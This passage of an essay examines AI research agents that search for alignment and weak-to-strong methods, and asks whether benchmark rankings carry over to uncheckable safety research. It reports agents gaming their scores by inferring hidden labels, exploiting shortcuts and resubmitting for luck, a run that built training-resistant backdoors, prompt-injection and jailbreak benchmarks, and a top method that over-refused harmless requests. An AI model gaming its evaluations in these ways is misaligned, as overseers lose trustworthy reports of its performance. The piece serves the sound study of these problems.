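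Someone who sees each score before making the next submission can score higher than luck alone would allow, by keeping whatever happens to suit those particular questions. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies AI research agents that work this way and warns that their validation scores can in principle differ greatly from their true performance. The gap isn't always large in practice, since years of reuse barely changed the ranking of models on ImageNet. But *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on machine-learning competitions in which choosing an agent's final entry by its test score, instead of by its validation score, a proxy that measures the same task, raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points.

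### A search by nine agents

Wen and colleagues ran a search of this kind on weak-to-strong training. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel from different starting directions and shared their findings and code. The strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion parameters, and the weak supervisor was a Qwen chat model with half a billion. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time.

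Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000.

The agents' figure is the highest of many submissions to the same test, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set. Limiting submissions reduced exploitation of the scoring only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. Still, luck probably doesn't explain most of a gain this large.

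Several quite different methods did well. One with a PGR of 0.93 used contrast-consistent search (CCS) to decide which weak labels to trust. Inserted words and opinions easily misled CCS in the stress tests described earlier, so a high score on ordinary chat data is weak evidence that the method would work on tasks with such cues.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, tries to correct the weak supervisor's labels before the student learns from them:

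1. Before any training, ask the strong model which of the two replies is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. Record how strongly it leans towards one of them each time.
2. For each pair of replies, note the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average leaning, how much that leaning varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. Estimate how often the supervisor is right about pairs with those features. No gold labels are available, so the method looks for the error rates that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable.
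4. Use Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the strong model's leaning. The result, called a posterior, is the probability that a given reply is the better one.
5. Fine-tune the strong model on these probabilities.
6. Estimate the supervisor's reliability again, now using the trained student's predictions, and recompute the probabilities. The method goes through two rounds of training and recomputing.

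Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor is right about 60% of such pairs, the probability that A is better is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

The student therefore learns to prefer A, even though the label favors B. If the supervisor is right about 90% of such pairs, the probability falls to about 0.21 and the student learns to prefer B. But if the strong model gives A and B equal probability, the student follows the label whenever the supervisor is right more than half the time, and the method has no information with which to correct a wrong label.

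### From chat to mathematics, code and production

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and code, and only one worked on both. According to Anthropic, that method, the agents' best, recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, about double the best human-tuned method's result on code. The other, which relied on the answers the student gave before training, recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in code.

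The agents' best method stayed ahead on both new tasks. The other one had beaten the human-tuned methods on chat but fell behind the best of them on code. The researchers allowed themselves to adjust settings for the new tasks, but not to change the methods. Adjusting settings normally requires gold labels, so these results may be better than a developer could get on an uncheckable task.

The researchers also tried the posterior-label method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences for helpful replies. It gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had a PGR of 0.78, while another method reached 0.97. Nobody reported trying the 0.97 method in production, so this result doesn't show whether the ranking would have held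 there.

Wen and colleagues explain that the untrained model's leanings on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they did not elicit its knowledge well enough, because they asked it to pick A or B in a single token without reasoning first. They also conclude more generally that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were found on, and work elsewhere only if those features are present.

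Searching on small models can also eliminate methods that would work on large ones. Methods that used reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed in these experiments because the models weren't capable enough, but Wen and colleagues think these methods might succeed with stronger models. A ranking made on small models would put them near the bottom, and a developer might never try them again.

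### How the agents exploited the scoring

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem they were given. On math tasks, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the weak supervisor. On coding tasks, agents identified which model had probably written a solution and used that model's record to guess whether the solution was right. They also ran code to see whether it worked, tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest, and inferred hidden labels from changes in the score.

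Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. But none of the researchers had predicted the exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The researchers used only the chat preferences dataset for the main search because it was harder to exploit.

Wen and colleagues included out-of-distribution tests, using mathematics problems from a different source and harder coding problems. High-scoring methods that relied on shortcuts passed these tests too, probably because the shortcuts still worked on the new problems. A change of source or difficulty exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the pattern the shortcut depends on. For example, the most common answer can still be a good guess on a new mathematics exam, but it would be a bad guess on a research question where most models share a misconception, and there would be no answer key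 to show this.

### Ten failures, several benchmarks each

Wen and colleagues recommended searching on several datasets and then testing on new ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used a similar design. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train ten alignment failures out of small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy and prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is processing. These methods change a model's behaviour rather than supervise a stronger model, but selecting them by a score raises the same problem.

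Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if there is any benchmark on which a method fails to beat the baseline. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks therefore scores 0, while one that closes 50% on each scores 50%.

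Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the benchmark questions. A monitoring model read each method's code before it ran. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced scores in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

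In Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Chen and colleagues then checked them in three ways. On a benchmark the agents had not been told about, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The second check used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the result. The selected methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

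The number of benchmarks seems to matter. In one experiment, a team working on prompt injection had only one benchmark to optimise against. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two other prompt-injection benchmarks it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed only 2.0% of it. It closed 69.4% on InjecAgent, the benchmark that the main study had kept hidden for this failure. Checking the method only on InjecAgent would have suggested that it generalized very well.

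A repeat of the experiment used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Three teams each optimised for a different benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but the winners' average change on the benchmarks they had not optimised for was within 0.03 of zero.

### The top of the leaderboard

Beating the untrained model doesn't show that the leaderboard put the methods in the right order. Chen and colleagues partly tested whether the order was right by auditing methods from different positions on two leaderboards. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

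| Position on the benchmark leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The leaderboard helped separate bad methods from decent ones, but it was little help in choosing among the better half. On deception, the top-ranked method did slightly worse than the middle-ranked one, though the difference is well within the uncertainty. On prompt injection, the middle-ranked method's audit score was 5.3 points better than the bottom-ranked method's, while the top-ranked method's was only 0.4 points better than the middle-ranked method's.

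Chen and colleagues leave this question open because they audited only four methods for each failure. The benchmarks may not distinguish between methods beyond a certain point, in which case a longer search would raise the benchmark score without making the model any safer. Alternatively, the small models may already be about as safe as half an hour of training can make them, or the audit scores may keep improving too slowly for four methods to reveal it.

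A clearer reversal appeared in another experiment, in which agents searching for methods could try only those that a judge considered surprising. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that on sycophancy, the best surprising method closed 34% of the benchmark gap, against 23% for the best method from the ordinary search. But the surprising method did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, both methods closed 41% of the gap, yet the surprising one was far safer in the audit. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have chosen the wrong method for sycophancy and had no reason to prefer either for power seeking.

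The highest scores can also come from behaviour that nobody wants. In a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, this time scored by Petri on ten kinds of harm combined, the researchers rejected the top submission, which scored 48.0, because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed their checks scored 21.6, and every submission that scored between the two also refused too many harmless requests.

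The researchers knew to look for excessive refusals because refusing is an obvious way to seem safe, but they might not know what to look for on an uncheckable task. Even their checks on general ability in the main study were fairly loose. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the tests were too small for drops of that size to count as significant.

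### Why the later methods transferred better

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score that guided the search | PGR on chat preferences | Geometric mean over three to five benchmarks |
| What agents submitted | Predictions | A trained model |
| Tests kept out of the search | Mathematics and code | A hidden benchmark and Petri audits |
| What changed in those tests | The task | The questions or setting, for the same failure |
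| Standard for success | Share of the gap recovered | Improvement on the untrained model |

Searching on several benchmarks is the best-supported explanation, because methods selected on one benchmark mostly failed on others. Submitting a trained model also rules out some of the exploits that Wen and colleagues saw, such as inferring labels by changing one prediction at a time.

The methods also had to generalize across a smaller change in task. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose hidden benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the benchmarks used in the search. For deception, they treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and tested only for the first. For some failures they couldn't find a separate benchmark, so they split one in two. Moving a method from chat preferences to code is a larger change, and moving from any of these tasks to judging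 alignment research may be larger still.

The standard for success was also lower, since a method only had to improve on an untrained model. A method can do that on every test and still do worse than a rival method on a new one. The method that recovered 0.47 of the gap on code also met this standard.

Automated search can work on a large model. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 enough to close 65% of the safety gap, close to the released model's 72%. But the agent searched directly on the model it was trying to improve, and Petri provided both the score for the search and the final result. This result doesn't contradict the failure on Claude Sonnet 4, because it doesn't show that a method chosen on small models will work on a large one.

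Every test in both studies is still checkable. Wen and colleagues had gold labels for chat, mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues say their results cover only failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The Petri audits have no answer key, but a person can read a transcript and usually see whether the model obeyed a hidden instruction or helped with a harmful request. Anthropic says such audits are only proxies for misalignment in real use.

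*automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a forum post by researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes a search on a less checkable task. The researchers asked agents to gather evidence that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers and to write a blog post about it. AI judges scored each version. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had decided that the scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher score.

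In another of their runs, agents had to give a model a back door that would survive further training. The first methods already got the highest possible score, so the agents designed harder tests of their own and used them to find a better method. The researchers considered this by far their most successful run, and when they repeated it, the agents did much the same.

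## Ways to test the prediction without an answer key

A developer who ranks oversight methods on exam questions and then relies on that ranking for safety research is predicting that the ranking will hold there too. Nobody can check that prediction on the safety research itself, but researchers can make many similar predictions about tasks whose answers they have but agree not to look at until they have made their predictions. They can then count how often the predictions were right.

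### Holding out whole domains

One design requires scores for every method on every family of tasks, or domain. Researchers set one domain aside, rank the methods on the rest, and write down the order they expect on the one they set aside. They then score the methods on that domain to check the prediction, and repeat the process for each domain. Most published comparisons can't be used this way because few studies test the same methods on the same tasks.

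This invented example shows the percentage accuracy of six methods on eight domains. The forecast for each domain ranks the methods by their average accuracy on the other seven, and the order is always A, B, C, D, E, F. The last two columns show the rank correlation between the forecast and the result, and the percentage points lost by choosing A, the forecast winner.

| Domain set aside | A | B | C | D | E | F | Rank correlation | Loss |
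|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 80 | 76 | 74 | 71 | 69 | 64 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reading | 78 | 77 | 72 | 70 | 66 | 65 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Law | 75 | 73 | 74 | 68 | 67 | 62 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 79 | 74 | 73 | 72 | 65 | 66 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Code | 72 | 75 | 70 | 69 | 64 | 61 | 0.94 | 3 |
| Chess | 70 | 69 | 71 | 66 | 63 | 60 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Images | 77 | 74 | 72 | 67 | 68 | 63 | 0.94 | 0 |
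| Chat preferences | 61 | 66 | 62 | 65 | 70 | 64 | −0.43 | 9 |

The forecasts are useful, with an average correlation of 0.77 and an average loss of 1.6 points, compared with 6.3 for picking a method at random. But on chat preferences A comes last, and choosing it loses 9 points, while a random pick would lose about 5. Method B loses more on average (2.6 points) but never more than 5, so a cautious developer who doesn't know the target might prefer B to the forecast winner.

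Eight domains are very few, and adding questions doesn't make up for it. Suppose A's true lead over B varies between domains with a standard deviation of τ, and measuring the lead in one domain adds a sampling error with a standard deviation of e. Over K domains,

standard error of the average lead = √((τ² + e²) / K)

If τ is 6 points and e is 4 points, about right for 250 questions per domain, the standard error with eight domains is 2.5 points. Using a hundred times as many questions in each domain would reduce it only to 2.1, but using four times as many domains would reduce it to 1.3. Even if we knew the average lead exactly, the lead in a new domain would typically differ from it by about 6 points.

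If a forecast picked the best method in eight out of eight domains, its true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 domains without a failure. Both figures assume the domains are unrelated. School mathematics and Olympiad mathematics, for example, together probably provide little more evidence than a single domain.

Researchers have to freeze each method before they see the new labels, including the settings, which Wen and colleagues adjusted for mathematics and code.

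Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *DataFlex-RL* that leaving out one domain can change a ranking. They compared ways of choosing and weighting a model's practice material in reinforcement learning. These are not oversight methods, but they raise the same problem. They ranked nine training set-ups on six benchmarks, five in mathematics and one in science, and again on twelve benchmarks that also covered logic. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, even though the twelve benchmarks include the original six.

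With nine entries, a correlation of −0.33 could easily be chance. Liang and colleagues repeated each set-up in their main experiment with 12 random seeds, and none of the eight ways of selecting or weighting answers clearly beat treating all answers equally. When methods barely differ, their order is mostly noise and will change in a held-out domain. So it makes sense to repeat the runs within each domain before asking whether the order carries over.

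Some properties may carry over between types of task better than accuracy does. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) ranked 12 models by how useful their written reasoning was to a weaker model. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 across science questions, law-school admission questions and mathematics. Rankings by accuracy had a correlation of only 0.52 between science and mathematics. This result is about models rather than oversight methods, but it might be worth forecasting a method's rank from how well a weak judge can use its output.

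### Tasks that only experts can judge

Held-out domains still consist mostly of exam-like questions. Bowkis and colleagues, who worry mainly about unnoticed errors in automated safety research, propose two kinds of test closer to research. One uses fuzzy tasks that experts can supervise easily but non-experts can't, such as deciding whether a medical trial supports its conclusion. Non-experts judge an AI system's work using each oversight method, and comparing their judgments with the experts' verdicts shows which method helped most.

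This is sandwiching applied to fuzzy tasks. To test whether rankings transfer, researchers would use results on crisp tasks to predict the order of the methods before seeing the experts' verdicts. They could also vary the judges' expertise. If one method is best with graduate students and another with school-leavers, a ranking made with a small gap in expertise is a poor guide to the ranking with a large gap.

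Bowkis and colleagues particularly want tasks where the pieces of evidence share assumptions, because they think existing protocols combine such evidence badly. They also suggest a contest in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The hidden errors serve as the answer key, so no expert has to find them to create one. But the contest only covers errors the first team or its agent can invent.

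In an expert-gap test, the judge doesn't know the answer but experts do. The test scores methods against the experts' answers, so it misses errors that fool experts and non-experts alike, which may be the ones that matter most in safety research. A method that led every non-expert to agree with the experts would get a perfect score, even if the experts were wrong.

### Questions settled after training

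Bowkis and colleagues also propose using research problems that people solved after a model's training cutoff, so that answers exist but the model can't have read them. Older models are weaker, but there are more of these problems to test them on because more research has been completed since their cutoffs.

In one suggested experiment, researchers train agents on different proxy tasks and see which agent does best on the completed problems. In another, an agent receives the notes, code and meeting records of a finished project up to some point and has to continue the work. Researchers could compare oversight methods in the same way. Each method would judge the agent's conclusions using only what people knew at the time, and researchers would rank the methods by how well their judgments matched the eventual result.

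The main practical difficulty is leakage, because a model may have seen a preprint or a talk before the paper came out. A commenter on the forum post *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* suggests giving the model only a paper's title and authors and asking for as many details as it can recall. Guesses from a model that certainly predates the paper would show how much a model can get right from the title alone.

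The later event also has to measure the right thing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature that stopped in 2025, then compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities in broad direction but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison measures how well a model anticipates a field, and the field's own choices in 2026 may have been mistaken. *TastyBench* uses how quickly papers gain citations, which is easy to measure but partly reflects fashion.

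Even with perfect records, a test like this and an expert-gap test both sample only questions that someone managed to settle. Suppose 30 of 100 open questions are settled within a year. Method A is right on 80% of those and 50% of the rest, while method B is right on 70% and 60%. A leads by 10 points on the settled questions, but over all 100 questions B is right on 63% and A on 59%.

Researchers can compare questions that took a month to settle with questions that took two years. If one oversight method's lead over another shrinks as the delay grows, they have reason to distrust the ranking on questions that are still open. If the lead doesn't shrink, the open questions may still differ in some way unrelated to delay.

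### Experts' opinions as labels

We may never find out which of two research proposals was better, so experts' opinions are the only labels available. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models share experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research, using a benchmark of 92 pairs.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed with colleagues outside their pair on only 53% of comparisons, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 68% among judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion.

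For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one such researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The filtering was needed to get usable labels, but it also removed the comparisons that experts found hardest, which are closest to an uncheckable task.

The best model, Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs. The other models' scores were indistinguishable from chance. If the 92 pairs were independent, the 95% interval around 60% would run from about 50% to 70%, but it should be wider because the pairs reuse 50 proposals. If none of the 19 models Baig and colleagues plotted had preferences related to the researchers' own, the highest score would still be about 60% on average.

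Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's score was not just luck. The score rose from 48% to 60% as the model was allowed more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time.

Even so, these scores are evidence against the idea that progress on checkable tasks automatically brings better research judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks.

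Models do better on other measures of research judgement, at least where experiments give a result. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. So models may trail human researchers more in choosing what to study than in research as a whole.

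A low score on TASTE can also mean that the model and the researchers have different tastes. Baig and colleagues examined why the researchers disagreed with each other. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about what would work, which a later experiment might settle. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which no experiment can settle. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* says the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thinks neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

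Some of the models' failures came from focusing on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models often did this even though they had the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question rose by 17 points. If changing the prompt can matter that much, TASTE scores may partly reflect how models are asked for a judgement.

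TASTE ranks models, but researchers could use the same proposals to rank oversight methods. Non-experts would choose between proposals with the help of debate, consultancy or some other method, and each method's score would be how often their choices matched the researchers' labels. If two methods each matched about 65% of the labels on 92 pairs, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Halving that error would take around 370 pairs.

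Noisy labels would shrink the differences further. Suppose a better proposal exists in each pair and the label identifies it with probability q. If errors in the labels are independent of the methods' errors,

measured lead = (2q − 1) × true lead

If researchers are equally reliable and make independent mistakes, 77% agreement implies that q is about 0.87, so a true lead of 10 points would appear as about 7. Independent mistakes don't change the expected order of the methods. A shared bias, such as a preference for familiar techniques, could reverse that order by raising the score of whichever method steers non-experts towards those techniques.

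### Agreement between methods

Every design so far needs somebody's labels for the task that stands in for the target. Agreement needs none, because anyone can count how often two methods give the same answer. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used this to estimate how image classifiers perform on unfamiliar pictures:

1. Measure each classifier's accuracy on familiar pictures, which have labels.
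2. Count how often each pair of classifiers agrees on the familiar pictures, and how often it agrees on the new ones.
3. Plot these two agreement rates against each other and fit a straight line.
4. If the points lie close to the line, use the same line to convert each classifier's accuracy on familiar pictures into an estimate for the new ones.

The line works best on a scale that stretches out values near 0 and 1. With Φ⁻¹ as the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, the estimate is

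Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + intercept

Baek and colleagues added artificial fog to the pictures in CIFAR-10. For a classifier that was right on 90% of the ordinary pictures, the agreement line predicts 81% accuracy on the foggy ones, and the line they fitted to the true accuracies gives 80%. Where the points lay close to a line, the average error was 2 percentage points or less.

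This method can't predict a reversal, because a rising line keeps every classifier in the same order, but it can show that one is possible. When classifiers were tested on tissue slides from new hospitals, their accuracy on familiar slides was a poor predictor of their accuracy on the new ones, and their agreement rates were just as scattered. Someone without labels for the new slides could have seen the scatter in the agreement rates and distrusted the old ranking.

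Applying this to oversight would mean trusting a regularity that researchers have confirmed only where they had labels. Baek and colleagues used at least 150 classifiers for most of their tests, while six oversight methods give only 15 pairs. The slopes and intercepts of the two lines matched for neural networks but not for other kinds of classifier, which gives little reason to expect a match when people judge debates. The procedure also needs labelled familiar data, because agreement on the new data alone would not give an accuracy.

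If methods made independent errors, agreement would reveal a good deal more. For yes-or-no questions, write u for twice a method's accuracy minus 1. For any two methods,

2 × agreement − 1 = u₁ × u₂

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Solving the three equations gives accuracies of 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. But accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit equally well, and they reverse the ranking. We have to assume that the methods do better than chance, or check a few answers, to know which solution is right.

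Shared errors are a bigger problem, because that assumption is no longer enough to recover the ranking. Suppose A, B and C give the same answers to 80% of the questions and are right on four-fifths of those. On the other 20%, A and B agree with each other and C gives the opposite answer. If A and B are right on those, they score 84% and C scores 64%. If they share a misconception, the scores are reversed. The agreement rates are the same in both cases. Labels for the undisputed questions wouldn't help either, so the labelled questions have to include some of the disputed ones.

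Consistency within a single method has the same weakness. Work on contrast-consistent search showed that a probe can be perfectly consistent about something other than the truth. Inconsistency is more informative, because a method that accepts both a statement and its negation on 12% of questions has given at least one wrong answer on each of those questions.

How often two methods disagree also limits how much the choice between them can matter, since only the questions they answer differently can make one more accurate than the other. If they give the same answers to 97% of the target questions, their accuracy differs by at most 3 percentage points, whatever the right answers are. A developer can calculate this limit on the uncheckable task itself. If the methods disagree on 30% of the questions, the limit is too high to rule out a large difference, but the developer knows which questions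 the choice depends on and can ask experts to focus on those.
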